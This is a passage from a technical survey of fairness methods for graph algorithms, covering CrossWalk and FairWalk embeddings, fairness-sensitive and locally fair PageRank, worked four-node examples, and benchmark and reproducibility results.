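Khajehnejad and colleagues define disparity as the variance in an algorithm's performance across groups. They applied CrossWalk mostly to DeepWalk and tested it on three tasks. They used two real networks and two synthetic networks of 500 nodes each. One real network consisted of 441 Rice University students who were friends on Facebook, 344 of them aged 20 and 97 aged 18 or 19. The other consisted of 3,560 Twitter accounts, of which 2,598 were politically neutral, 782 liberal and 180 conservative.

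The influence task is to choose a few people to receive a message first so that it spreads to as many others as possible. The researchers grouped the node vectors into 40 clusters, started the message at the central node of each, and simulated its spread through the original network. They measured disparity as the variance across groups in the proportion of members the message reached. On the Rice network and on the synthetic network with two groups, CrossWalk reduced disparity much more than FairWalk did, and total reach fell very slightly. On Twitter, disparity was higher with FairWalk than with plain DeepWalk, while CrossWalk reduced disparity and increased total reach.

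For link prediction, a classifier learned to distinguish real links from absent ones. Disparity measured how much its accuracy varied across types of link, such as those within the older group and those between age groups. CrossWalk had less disparity than FairWalk on both real networks, with slightly lower accuracy.

In the classification test, the researchers used the Rice students' vectors to predict each student's college, and compared accuracy between the age groups. Averaged over 200 runs, CrossWalk again had less disparity than FairWalk.

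The Rice network also shows the effect of α. About 63% of the younger students' link ends lead to older students, but only about 11% of the older students' link ends lead to younger ones. The classification test used α = 0.5, which gives a walker at a student with friends in both age groups an even chance of crossing to the other group. Walks therefore cross far more often from the older group, and somewhat less often on average from the younger group.

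CrossWalk helps most when few links connect the groups. In synthetic networks where links between groups were nearly as common as links within them, plain DeepWalk already spread influence fairly.

Attempts to repeat these results had mixed success. *[Re] CrossWalk* rewrote the code from scratch and only partly reproduced the fairness gains, for classification and influence but not for link prediction, because the published parameters did not always give similar results. It did confirm that CrossWalk preserves the structure of the network. *Reproducibility study of the Fairness-enhanced Node Representation Learning* reports results that agree with the original paper and concludes that CrossWalk reduces disparity, but notes that the randomness of the walks makes close comparison difficult and that the original paper omits key settings.

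The settings can matter more than the choice of method. Vetter, Forth and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fairness Through Controlled (Un)Awareness in Node Embeddings* that tuning CrossWalk's parameters can make a sensitive attribute much harder or much easier to infer from the vectors. This fits the way α works, since a value below β keeps walks inside their own group and pushes the groups apart in the vectors, while a larger value mixes them. Another version of the paper reports that under-represented groups benefited more from the method.

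### A benchmark on seven networks

In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ten fairness methods, including FairWalk and CrossWalk on top of DeepWalk, under common conditions on a two-class node classification task. They measured accuracy by AUC, the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random positive node above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50. They measured fairness by the parity gap, the difference in percentage points between two groups' rates of positive predictions.

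| Network | DeepWalk AUC | FairWalk AUC | CrossWalk AUC | DeepWalk gap | FairWalk gap | CrossWalk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z (social network) | 66.5 | 64.9 | 59.0 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Pokec-n (social network) | 61.9 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| German Credit | 56.9 | 54.1 | 51.4 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Credit Defaulter | 53.6 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Recidivism | 87.2 | 72.1 | 82.9 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
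| AMiner-S (co-authors) | 73.6 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| AMiner-L (co-authors) | 82.7 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

Both methods narrowed the gap on all seven networks, from an average of 6.9 points to about 3.2 for FairWalk and 3.3 for CrossWalk. Average AUC fell by 2 to 3 points, but the change varied widely between networks. FairWalk's AUC fell by 15 points on the recidivism network, while both methods were more accurate than DeepWalk on the larger co-author network.

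CrossWalk's gap of only 0.4 on German Credit is weak evidence of fairness, because the AUC was 51.4, barely better than guessing, and a classifier that has learned almost nothing is unlikely to favour one group. On the two Pokec networks, the gaps varied by more than a point between runs, so the differences between FairWalk and CrossWalk there are not reliable.

FairWalk had the smaller gap on five of the seven networks, so the benchmark doesn't support the claim that CrossWalk is generally fairer. The two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable, however. Dong and colleagues chose each method's settings by its loss on validation data, not by its fairness, and CrossWalk has more settings that could be chosen badly. The fairness measures also differed. The CrossWalk experiments compared how well an algorithm works for each group, and the closest measure in the benchmark is the largest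 difference in accuracy between groups. On that measure, some graph neural network methods, which also use node attributes, clearly did better than FairWalk and CrossWalk.

Dong and colleagues recommend FairWalk and CrossWalk to practitioners who care more about equal rates of positive predictions than about accuracy or running time. They suggest that the two methods do well partly because they ignore node attributes, which can also carry bias. Both methods take longer to run than most of the neural networks in the benchmark, mainly because they rely on random walks. Changing the transition probabilities adds little time.

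### Why neither method guarantees a target share

None of these experiments measured a group's share of PageRank. The two-group formula, p(R) = w s + (1 − w) y/(x + y), shows what would happen to it. Suppose that every node has neighbours of both colours. FairWalk then makes the walker cross from red to blue half the time and from blue to red half the time, so x = y = 1/2. The weight w becomes γ, and the formula reduces to

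p(R) = γs + (1 − γ)/2.

The red share ends up near one half regardless of the group's size. In the dblp network, where 17% of the authors are women, FairWalk with γ = 0.15 would raise their share from 0.16 to 0.45 if every author had co-authors of both genders.

At the other extreme, if no node has neighbours of both colours, FairWalk changes nothing. Real networks lie between the two, and the outcome depends on how much time the walker spends at nodes with neighbours of only one colour. FairWalk doesn't compute that time or take the target share as an input.

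Rahman and colleagues suggest adjusting the rule to match other notions of fairness, such as the real-world ratio between groups. Kariotakis and Konar write FairWalk in such a general form, in which the walker picks the red group with probability φ and the blue group with probability 1 − φ. If every node has neighbours of both colours, this gives

p(R) = γs + (1 − γ)φ.

The result equals φ only when φ is the population share s, because uniform restarts keep pulling the red share towards s. Nodes whose neighbours are all one colour add a further error, which can move the red share away from φ. In the four-node example, φ = 0.25 is the population share, but the hub already sends the walker to r one time in three. Reducing this to one in four lowers the red share from 0.176 to 0.144. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues meet the target with a variant that adjusts the restarts and jumps to the missing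 group when a node has no links to it.

CrossWalk's parameter α doesn't set a target share. The same α applies to both groups, so if every node has neighbours of both colours, x and y both equal α and y/(x + y) is one half for every value of α. Changing α then changes only w, so the red share stays between s and one half. In the dblp case, α = 0.1 would give women 0.35 and α = 0.5 would give them 0.45. No value above 0 would give them exactly their 17%, and none would give them more than half. Where many nodes have neighbours of only one colour, as in the four-node example, other shares are possible, but finding the right α would take trial and error, and a suitable value may not exist.

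Kariotakis and Konar measured how far FairWalk and CrossWalk miss the targets on real networks. Their measure, the fairness violation, is the average over all groups of the squared difference between a group's share and its target. With two groups, this is the square of the error in the red share, so a miss of 0.1 counts as 0.01. Both methods missed the targets substantially, on networks with two groups and on Twitch networks with four, so Kariotakis and Konar left them out of their main comparison.

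On each two-group network except the political blogs, FairWalk, CrossWalk and two methods by Wang and colleagues that adjust link weights by optimisation all had the same violation. Rules this different should not normally produce identical group shares, so the measurements are better evidence that FairWalk and CrossWalk miss their targets than of how far each one misses.

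## Changing where the walk restarts

Fairness-Sensitive PageRank (FSPR), by Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues, takes the target share φ as an input, unlike FairWalk and CrossWalk. It leaves the links and the transition matrix P unchanged and computes a restart vector v that gives the red group a share of exactly φ. Earlier researchers had used the restart vector to favour particular pages. Topic-sensitive PageRank, for example, restarts the walker only at pages on a chosen topic.

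### Which shares are within reach

The red group's overall share is p(R) = vᵀQ_R, where v is the restart vector and Q_R[j] is the red share of node j's personalised PageRank. If the walker jumps uniformly from dead ends, Q_R depends only on P and γ, so it stays fixed as v changes.

A target φ is reachable exactly when it lies between the smallest and the largest entry of Q_R. One direction of the proof is immediate, since a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages. For the other direction, take a node i with Q_R[i] ≤ φ and a node j with Q_R[j] ≥ φ. If both equal φ, restarting at either one is enough. Otherwise, let the walker restart at j with probability

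π = (φ − Q_R[i]) / (Q_R[j] − Q_R[i])

and at i with probability 1 − π. The average is then φ.

In the four-node example, Q_R is 0.148 for the hub, 0.319 for the red leaf and 0.119 for each blue leaf. Any target from 0.119 to 0.319 is therefore reachable, including the population share of 0.25. A target of 0.5 is unreachable because even a walker that always restarts at r must move to the hub as soon as it follows a link.

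Changing the restart vector cannot always raise the red group's share of PageRank to its share of the population. If all three leaves were red, the red group would make up 75% of the nodes, but Q_R would be 0.444 for the hub and 0.556 for each leaf, so no restart vector could raise the red share of PageRank above 0.556.

### Choosing among the restart vectors

Usually many restart vectors meet the target. In the example, the proof's method with nodes b1 and r reaches 0.25 by restarting the walk at r 66% of the time and at b1 34%. But b1 then scores 0.187 and b2 only 0.119, although the two have identical positions in the network.

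FSPR instead picks the vector whose scores are closest to the original PageRank, p_O. It solves

minimise ‖xᵀQ − p_Oᵀ‖²

subject to xᵀQ_R = φ, Σ x[i] = 1, and 0 ≤ x[i] ≤ 1 for every node i.

The utility loss to minimise is the sum of the squared changes in the scores. It is convex in x and the constraints are linear, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard solvers can find it.

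Turning the PageRank equation round shows what limits the solution. The restart vector that produces a given set of scores is

v[j] = (p[j] − (1 − γ) Σᵢ p[i] P[i, j]) / γ,

and it must not be negative. So the program looks for the nearest scores with a red share of φ in which no node scores less than it receives through its links. In the example, the solutions are as follows.

| Target φ | Restarts at h | Restarts at r | Restarts at each blue leaf | Score of h | Score of each blue leaf |
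|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.176 (original) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.472 | 0.176 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.448 | 0.151 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.444 | 0.128 |
| 0.319 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.119 |

At φ = 0.25, FSPR lowers the score of each of the three blue nodes by 0.025, and r gains 0.074. No other scores with a red share of 0.25 are closer to the original. From about φ = 0.26, the walk no longer restarts at the hub. The hub receives 0.444 through its links alone and can't drop below that, so the rest of the loss comes from the blue leaves.

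Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues adapt the program to targeted fairness within a chosen subset S by changing only the first constraint. Tsioutsiouliklis's master's thesis, *Fairness Aware Ranking & Recommendations in Networks* (2020), adds an option for when S is the top k nodes. Extra linear constraints keep each of these nodes above every node outside S, so the score moves between groups without any node leaving the top k.

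### Computing the red shares without inverting a matrix

Q_R is a sum of columns of Q, and Q is the inverse of an n × n matrix, which is slow to compute for a large network. But we can find the red shares without computing all of Q by adding two absorbing nodes, one red and one blue, which the walker can enter but never leave. Whenever the walker would have restarted, it moves instead to the absorbing node that matches the colour of its current node.

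Since Q[i, j] is the probability that a walker who starts at i is at j when the next restart comes, that walker ends up in the red absorbing node with probability Q_R[i]. Tsioutsiouliklis proves this with the theory of absorbing Markov chains. The probabilities satisfy

Q_R[i] = (1 − γ) Σⱼ P[i, j] Q_R[j], plus γ if i is red,

and repeated substitution solves this just as it solves the PageRank equation. Starting from zeros in the example, the red leaf's value runs 0.2, 0.2, 0.243, 0.243, 0.270 and so on towards 0.319. This takes about as long as running PageRank once, and the smallest and largest results show at once whether a target is reachable.

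Solving the convex program takes much longer because the loss involves all of Q. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues suggest computing the rows of Q in parallel, as separate personalised PageRanks, or approximating them. Kariotakis and Konar found that the earlier fair PageRank methods they tested, including FSPR, could add more than 5,000% to PageRank's running time.

### Where it works and where it fails

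The two-group formula that gave typical red shares for walkers based at red and blue nodes in the books and blogs networks can also roughly estimate the reachable range. The table lists these estimates for all four real networks alongside FSPR's loss at φ = 0.5, which Tsioutsiouliklis measured as a multiple of the lower bound. This bound is the smallest loss possible for any scores with the target share, whether or not a random walk can produce them.

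| Network | Original red share | Typical Q_R, blue node | Typical Q_R, red node | FSPR's loss ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| books | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| blogs | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| dblp | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| twitter | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 2.7 |

FSPR does best on the books network. The network is polarised, so the red group's share of personalised PageRank depends heavily on whether the walk restarts at a left-leaning or right-leaning book. Small changes to many restart probabilities are therefore enough to move the group's total share. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues found that the loss almost reached the lower bound and that the new restart vector was still fairly uniform.

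In dblp, the loss stays close to the lower bound for targets up to 0.3 and rises steeply from 0.4. Very few authors have a red share above 0.4. By the recursion for Q_R, a woman whose co-authors are all typical women has a red share of about 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.29 ≈ 0.40. To get well above that, her co-authors must work mostly with women, which is rare in a field where 83% of authors are men.

For such targets, the program has to put nearly all the restarts on these few authors. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues plotted the restart vector for φ = 0.5 and found that it promoted a few nodes at the edge of the network. This is expected, since an author with many co-authors is likely to have worked with both men and women, while a small group of women who publish mainly with one another has few links to the rest of the network. The restarts raise these authors far above their original scores. If ten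 authors shared all the restarts equally, each would receive at least 0.015 of the total score from restarts alone, about 200 times the average score in a network of 13,015. The protected group reaches its target, but most of the gain goes to a few of its members and their neighbours.

The same problem arises in synthetic networks where colour plays no role in linking. With 30% red nodes and a target of 0.5, FSPR's loss was highest in these networks. Here x + y = 1, so w = γ, and with γ = 0.15 the typical red share is only 0.255 for a blue node and 0.405 for a red one. Homophily widens the gap between these two values and heterophily narrows it, but heterophily also raises the minority's original share towards 0.5, so less score has to move. In some cases FSPR found no solution.

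The twitter result needs a different explanation, because its range is wide. The target is only 0.07 below the original share, so the lower bound is very small and even a modest loss is many times larger. Popular accounts probably add to the loss. They get most of their score through links, so restarts that raise the scores of many of their neighbours raise their own scores by much more. The loss squares these changes, so the large ones count heavily.

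Kariotakis and Konar report a much worse result for the earlier methods in general. Even when the target equalled the original red share, these methods typically ended up at a total variation distance of around 0.5 from the original PageRank, so about half of the score had moved to different nodes. This can't be true of an exact FSPR solution, because at that target the uniform restart vector meets every constraint and has zero loss, so the program must return it. Either the figure describes the other baselines, or the solver stopped well short of the optimum.

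### Editing a personalised starting point

FSPR was designed for a single ranking of the whole network. Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and Kompatsiaris (2020), in *Applying Fairness Constraints on Graph Node Ranks under Personalization Bias*, studied the case where the walker restarts at query nodes that share an attribute, such as a political view. The scores then estimate which other nodes share it. If people in the protected group are reluctant to disclose the attribute, few of them will be among the query nodes, and the walk will spread that bias through the network.

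The pRule measures fairness by dividing the lower of the two groups' average scores by the higher. It is 1 when φ equals the population share, and by common convention a value of 0.8 or more is fair. In the four-node example with ordinary PageRank, the pRule is 0.176/0.275 = 0.64.

Their method first computes the usual personalised scores. It then gives each node i a new starting value proportional to

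a e^(−b(r[i] − q[i])) + (1 − a) e^(b(r[i] − q[i])),

where q[i] is the original starting value (1 for query nodes and 0 for the rest) and r[i] is the node's score divided by the highest score. The numbers a and b take one value for protected nodes and another for the rest, so there are only four parameters. The method adjusts them to raise the pRule while keeping the scores close to the original ones. Since the exponentials are never zero, every node receives some restarts. Multiplying the starting values by a constant for each group would do nothing for a protected group with no query nodes, because its values would stay at zero.

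FSPR searches over all starting values, but Krasanakis and colleagues argue that using only four parameters is safer, because fairness achieved with so little freedom should also hold among subsets of the nodes. They therefore reported the worse of two pRules, one for the whole network and one for nodes held out for testing. In the hardest test, none of the query nodes were protected. The protected attribute was gender in two small Facebook networks and political side in the Twitter network.

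| Method, with personalised PageRank | Facebook, 347 users: AUC | pRule | Facebook, 170 users: AUC | pRule | Twitter: AUC | pRule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53 | 0.69 | 54 | 0.74 | 58 | 0 |
| Scale each group's final scores | 51 | 0.75 | 52 | 0.73 | 49 | 0.25 |
| Edit the starting values | 53 | 0.95 | 52 | 0.93 | 49 | 0.93 |
| Edit, aiming only for 0.8 | 52 | 0.90 | 52 | 0.82 | 53 | 0.80 |

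Scaling makes the pRule exactly 1 over the whole network, so the low pRule figures for scaling come from the held-out nodes. Editing the starting values spread the correction much more evenly than scaling did.

The test provides little evidence about how well the method preserves accuracy, because the uncorrected scores reached an AUC of only 53 to 58, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. On Twitter, the attribute to predict was the opposite of the protected one, so a perfect prediction would have a pRule of 0 and any gain in fairness had to reduce accuracy.

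A later, larger study by Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021), *Prior Signal Editing for Graph Filter Posterior Fairness Constraints*, used 12 networks and added a term that keeps part of the original starting values. They report results as good as or better than those of earlier methods.

They also prove that the scores reach a local optimum if each small change to the starting values follows the direction that improves the objective fastest, with a relative error below γ/(2 − γ). The proof assumes two-way links and a symmetric version of P. The error limit is about 8% for γ = 0.15 and 0.5% for γ = 0.01. That is strict for a formula with a few parameters on a network of thousands of nodes, and the researchers say that only experiments can show whether the formula works in practice. *Graph Neural Network Surrogates of Fair Graph Filtering* (2023) replaces the formula with small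 neural networks, retrained for each network and set of starting values, which have more freedom to follow that direction.

None of these methods guarantees an exact share. The feasibility rule also applies to them, because the edited starting values are still a restart vector.

### The user's interests

Wang and colleagues object to editing a personalised restart vector because the vector represents a user's interests. They add that the modeller does not control the restart settings and that these settings do not describe the network itself, whereas a platform can act on a changed link weight by showing more or less of a contact's content.

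The objection is weak for a single ranking of a whole network, because whoever computes the ranking chooses the restart vector, and the uniform vector does not represent any particular user's interests.

The conflict between fairness and the ranking's purpose is much stronger when the walker restarts at one person. Suppose a service ranks accounts for b1 in the four-node example. With all restarts at b1, the red share is 0.119. Raising it to 0.25 requires moving at least 66% of the restarts away from b1, even if they all go to r, the node with the highest red share. The ranking would then reflect r's position in the network more than b1's, and b1's score would fall from 0.319 to 0.187. FSPR avoids this conflict only because it changes the restart vector of the overall ranking and leaves the personalised rankings, which are the rows of Q, unchanged.

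The query sets that Krasanakis and colleagues study lie between these two cases. A list of people known to hold a political view is a sample that can be biased by who was willing to be on it. If it is, restarting the walk at people missing from the list may bring the scores closer to what the user was looking for. This depends on why they are missing, which can't be determined from the network alone.

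## Making every step of the walk meet the target

In the four-node example, no restart vector can lift the red share above 0.319. A higher target requires a change in where the walker goes between restarts as well. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues change both in a second family of methods, Locally Fair PageRank (LFPR). A walk is locally fair if it moves to the red group with probability exactly φ from every node and also restarts there with probability φ. In symbols,

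Σ P[i, j] = φ for every node i, and Σ v[j] = φ,

where both sums run over the red nodes j. FSPR meets the target only in the long-run total, whereas a locally fair walk meets it at every step.

### Why the group share is exact

Summing the PageRank equation over the red nodes proves that the total comes out right:

p(R) = (1 − γ) Σᵢ p[i] × (chance of moving from i to a red node) + γ × (chance of restarting at a red node)

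= (1 − γ) φ Σᵢ p[i] + γφ

= (1 − γ) φ + γφ = φ.

The last line uses only the fact that the scores sum to 1. The proof does not depend on the links, the group sizes or γ, so the result holds for any network and any φ between 0 and 1.

The same argument applies to each round of the iteration that computes the scores. Any starting probabilities sum to 1, so the red share is φ after one round and stays there while the individual scores converge. Stopping early makes the individual scores less accurate, but the red share is still exactly φ.

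The proof needs both conditions. With uniform restarts, the red share falls between φ and the population share, as in the general form of FairWalk. Wang and colleagues used uniform restarts for every method they compared, including the locally fair ones. On the political blogs, where 48% of nodes are red, a target of 0.9 with γ = 0.15 then gives a red share of 0.837. The small misses they report for locally fair PageRank therefore come from the uniform restarts in their test.

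### The neighbourhood version

The simplest locally fair walk picks a colour first, red with probability φ and blue with probability 1 − φ. It then moves to a random neighbour of that colour. If the node has no neighbour of that colour, the walker jumps to a random member of the whole group. The transition matrix is

P = φ P_R + (1 − φ) P_B.

If node i links to out_R(i) red nodes, P_R[i, j] is 1/out_R(i) for each of them. If it links to none, the walker jumps to a random red node, so P_R[i, j] is 1/|R| for every red node j. P_B follows the same rule for blue nodes. The restart vector gives φ/|R| to each red node and (1 − φ)/|B| to each blue one. Apart from the jumps and the restarts, this is FairWalk with φ in place of equal chances for the two colours. Nodes with no out-links need no separate rule, because the walker jumps whichever colour is chosen.

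In the four-node example with φ = 0.25, the walker moves from the hub to r with probability 0.25 and to each blue leaf with probability 0.375. From any leaf it moves to the hub with probability 0.75. No leaf has a red neighbour, so with probability 0.25 it jumps to r, the only red node. (From r, that jump leads back to r.) Restarts still give each node 0.05, since 0.25 is the population share. The hub's score is

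p[h] = 0.8 × 0.75 × (1 − p[h]) + 0.05,

which gives p[h] = 0.65/1.6 ≈ 0.406. The red leaf scores exactly 0.25 and each blue leaf 0.172. Almost all of r's gain of 0.074 comes from the hub, which loses 0.066 because a quarter of the traffic from the leaves now bypasses it.

At φ = 0.5, a target no restart vector could reach, r scores 0.5, the hub 0.310 and each blue leaf 0.095. The red leaf r overtakes the hub and ranks first once φ passes about 0.365, although only one node links to it. This happens because a walker at a blue leaf can jump to r without a link between them, and at φ = 0.5 it does so half the time.

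### The residual version

The neighbourhood version can favour one neighbour heavily. If a node has one red and four blue neighbours and φ = 0.5, the red neighbour receives half of the node's score and each blue one an eighth. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues therefore also propose a version that gives each neighbour the same portion of the node's score, whatever its colour. The rest, called the residual, goes to the group that would otherwise fall short of its target.

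The size of the portion follows from the target. Suppose that red nodes make up less than φ of node i's neighbours. The out_B(i) blue neighbours must then receive 1 − φ between them, so each neighbour gets

ρ(i) = (1 − φ)/out_B(i),

and the residual for the red group is

δ_R(i) = φ − (1 − φ) out_R(i)/out_B(i).

If red nodes make up φ or more of the neighbours, each neighbour gets ρ(i) = φ/out_R(i), and the blue group receives the residual δ_B(i) = (1 − φ) − φ out_B(i)/out_R(i). A dead end passes on its whole score as residuals, a fraction φ to the red group and 1 − φ to the blue.

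For the node with one red and four blue neighbours, each neighbour gets 0.5/4 = 1/8 and the residual is 3/8. The red group receives 1/8 through the link and 3/8 from the residual, which adds up to the required half. The walker follows a random link with probability 5/8 and jumps to the red group with probability 3/8.

If q is the red fraction of a node's neighbours, the residual simplifies to (φ − q)/(1 − q) when q is below φ and to (q − φ)/q when it is above. The residual is zero when the neighbours already match the target and φ when they are all blue.

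### Where the residual goes

The method still has to decide which members of the group receive the residual. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues consider four policies:

- **Neighbourhood.** The residual goes to the node's own neighbours in the group that falls short, or to the whole group if it has none there. This reproduces the neighbourhood version.
- **Uniform.** Every member of the group gets an equal part.
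- **Proportional.** Each member gets a part in proportion to its original PageRank.
- **Optimised.** A search chooses the parts that keep the scores as close as possible to the original PageRank.

Under the last three policies, all nodes distribute their residuals in the same way. A list x gives each red node's share of the red residuals, and a list y gives each blue node's share of the blue residuals. The probability of moving from i to j is δ_R(i)x[j] + δ_B(i)y[j], plus ρ(i) if i links to j. A computer does not have to store these extra transitions, because in each round it can add up the red and blue residuals separately over all nodes and distribute the two totals according to x and y. A round therefore takes little longer than in ordinary PageRank.

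In the four-node example with φ = 0.25, one third of the hub's neighbours are red, which is above the target. Each leaf therefore gets 0.25 of the hub's score, and the residual 0.25 goes to the blue nodes, including the hub itself. The leaves' residuals all go to r. The last column gives each utility loss divided by the lower bound.

| Policy | Part of the hub's residual that returns to the hub | Score of h | Score of r | Score of each blue leaf | Loss ÷ lower bound |
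|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 0% | 0.406 | 0.25 | 0.172 | 1.35 |
| Uniform | 33% | 0.424 | 0.25 | 0.163 | 1.11 |
| Proportional | 57% | 0.438 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 1.02 |
| Optimised | 74% | 0.448 | 0.25 | 0.151 | 1.00 |

The policies differ only in how the blue nodes share their loss. At φ = 0.5 they all give the same scores, because every residual is then red and only r can receive it.

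Finding the optimised policy takes a lot of computation. The scores depend on x and y through a matrix inverse, and the loss is not convex in x and y, so Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues use a random search. At each step, the search tries random directions and follows the one that reduces the loss most. A penalty keeps each list summing to 1, and limits on the step size keep the entries from turning negative. Each direction tried requires a PageRank run, so a few hundred steps with a few hundred directions each take tens of thousands of runs. Kariotakis and Konar object that nothing guarantees the quality of the solution.

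A change of variables removes this difficulty. Instead of x and y, take the scores p as the unknowns. Some choice of x and y produces these scores exactly when they sum to 1, the red share is φ, and every node j satisfies

p[j] ≥ (1 − γ) Σ p[i] ρ(i) + γ v[j],

where the sum runs over the nodes i that link to j. The right-hand side is what node j receives through links and restarts, so the difference must come from residuals. When the red share is φ, the differences over the red nodes add up to exactly the red residuals available, and the same holds for blue. The differences therefore determine x and y. All these conditions are linear in p and the loss is convex in p, so this is a convex program like the one for FSPR. A standard solver could find the true minimum without inverting a matrix.

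### More than two groups

Wang and colleagues did not test the locally fair methods on networks with three or four groups because, they said, the methods do not extend directly to that case. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues say their algorithms can be extended but give no details.

The extension to more than two groups is short. In the neighbourhood version, the walker picks group k with probability φₖ, then moves to one of the node's neighbours in that group, or to a random member of the group if the node has no such neighbour. In the residual version, each neighbour gets the smallest ratio φₖ/outₖ(i) among the groups present in the neighbourhood, and each group then receives the rest of its share φₖ. With two groups, these rules reduce to the formulas above. The proof of exactness carries over group by group, provided that the restarts also follow the targets.

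### Utility loss and homophily

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues measured the utility loss of all four policies on their synthetic networks, and on the four real networks for targets from 0.1 to 0.9. For every method, the loss grew as the target moved away from the red group's original share. The locally fair methods avoided the sudden peaks in loss that FSPR showed.

The locally fair methods lost least in neutral networks and lost more as linking became more homophilic or more heterophilic, whereas FSPR lost most in neutral networks.

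The residual formula shows why: the further a neighbourhood's share of red nodes is from the target, in either direction, the more score has to be redirected. Take the growth model with 30% red nodes and a target of 0.5, and suppose that red nodes hold 30% of all link ends. With neutral linking, 30% of a typical newcomer's links go to red nodes, and its residual is 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29. With α = 0.9, about 79% of a red newcomer's links and 5% of a blue newcomer's go to red nodes, so their residuals are 0.37 and 0.48, or 0.44 on average. With α = 0.1, the red and blue newcomers' residuals swap, and the average is 0.40.

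The neighbourhood version was the most sensitive to homophily, most clearly on the books network, where its loss was high even though FSPR does best there. Suppose a left-leaning book has nine left-leaning neighbours and one right-leaning one. With φ = 0.5, the right-leaning neighbour receives half of the book's score instead of a tenth, and each of the others receives 0.056 of it. As a result, the books that connect the two sides rise far above their original scores in the plot.

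The uniform and proportional policies followed broadly the same trend as the neighbourhood version. The optimised policy did much better, and in many cases its loss was close to the lower bound. This suggests that much of the loss under the other policies comes from how they distribute the residual, since the optimised policy must meet the same probability φ at every node.

In dblp with φ = 0.5, the neighbourhood version raised women's scores across the network, whereas FSPR favoured a few authors. We cannot tell from a smaller utility loss alone how many members of the protected group benefit.

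### The price of a rule at every node

Locally fair walks include moves between unlinked nodes. In the four-node example, these jumps make up 15% of the neighbourhood version's moves between restarts at φ = 0.25, and 35% at φ = 0.5. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues interpret links as endorsements, so these jumps do not represent endorsements.

The uniform policy gives a node transitions to every member of the group that would otherwise receive too little probability from it. Wang and colleagues describe this as making the graph fully connected, which slightly overstates the change because the node gains transitions to only one group. In a large network, though, the number of new transitions is huge, and a platform could not implement them by showing more or less of an existing contact's posts.

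The jumps also weaken the influence of the real links on the scores. For a typical book in the books network, with about 3% of its links crossing to the other side, the residual at φ = 0.5 is 0.48. With γ = 0.15, the walker under the uniform or proportional policy then jumps or restarts in about 56% of its moves. On average, it follows fewer than one real link between jumps or restarts, compared with nearly six between restarts in ordinary PageRank. The jumps act like extra restarts, except that each lands in a group chosen to correct the balance at the node the walker has just left.

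Scores can change even when the red group's original total already meets the target. In the four-node example, setting φ to the red group's original share, 0.176, in the neighbourhood version leaves r's score unchanged but lowers the hub's from 0.472 to 0.430 and raises each blue leaf's from 0.176 to 0.197. The rule is meant to protect the red group, but its only member, r, drops from a tie with the leaves to last place because the hub now sends r 17.6% of its score instead of a third. The optimised policy can avoid this here, since a suitable y reproduces the original scores exactly, but not every network allows that.

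The locally fair methods may therefore account for part of the large movement of scores that Kariotakis and Konar reported at the original share. An exact FSPR solution could not produce that movement.

Wang and colleagues provide further evidence from MIND, a network of 2,269 nodes in two groups with almost no clustering by group. They compared the order of nodes within each group before and after the correction, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order does not change. The group whose target they varied held 0.26 of the score before the correction.

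| Target φ | Neighbourhood version | Uniform policy | Reweighted links, aiming only at the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.790 | 0.970 |
| 0.3 | 0.810 | 0.817 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.970 |
| 0.7 | 0.786 | 0.789 | 0.958 |
| 0.9 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.884 |

For the locally fair methods, the correlation is about 0.8 whether the target is close to the original share or far from it. Most of the disruption therefore comes from imposing the rule at every node rather than from changing the total. A likely cause is that nodes have only about five links each, so the mix of colours among a node's neighbours rarely matches the target, even when linking ignores colour. For example, a node with exactly five neighbours can't have 30% red neighbours. Homophily can't be the cause in this network.

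Wang and colleagues conclude that requiring every step to be fair is too rigid if the aim is only a fair total. Their argument is strong when the whole network has a single ranking, but weaker for services that rank nodes separately for each user, because only locally fair walks make every node's personalised PageRank fair as well.

### Targets for part of a network

Targeted fairness requires only that the red members of a chosen subset S hold a fraction φ of the subset's score. For the locally fair version, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues change only the nodes that link into S. Each of these nodes still sends the same total to S, but a fraction φ of it goes to the red members. Restarts that land in S follow the same split. Red members then receive φ of everything that reaches S, so they hold φ of its score.

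Suppose S consists of the three leaves in the four-node example and φ = 0.5. The hub sends half of its score to the red leaf r and a quarter to each blue leaf. Restarts still land on the leaves 75% of the time, but half of these now go to r. The red leaf scores 0.264 and each blue leaf 0.132, while the hub's score stays at 0.472. The rule needs no new links here because the hub already links to leaves of both colours. A jump is needed only when the members of S that a node links to are all the same colour.

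Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues tried this on dblp with φ = 0.3, first with S as the authors at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference, and then as those at SIGMOD, a database conference. With the neighbourhood version, the highest-scoring women were Susan Dumais at SIGIR and Jennifer Widom at SIGMOD, both authorities in their fields. With FSPR, they were Mounia Lalmas at SIGIR and Elke Rundensteiner at SIGMOD. The two methods shared two of their top three women at SIGIR but only one at SIGMOD, where FSPR's top three did not include Widom. Both methods give women the same share of the subset's score, so the target alone does not determine which women gain most.

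## Fair personalised PageRank for every starting node

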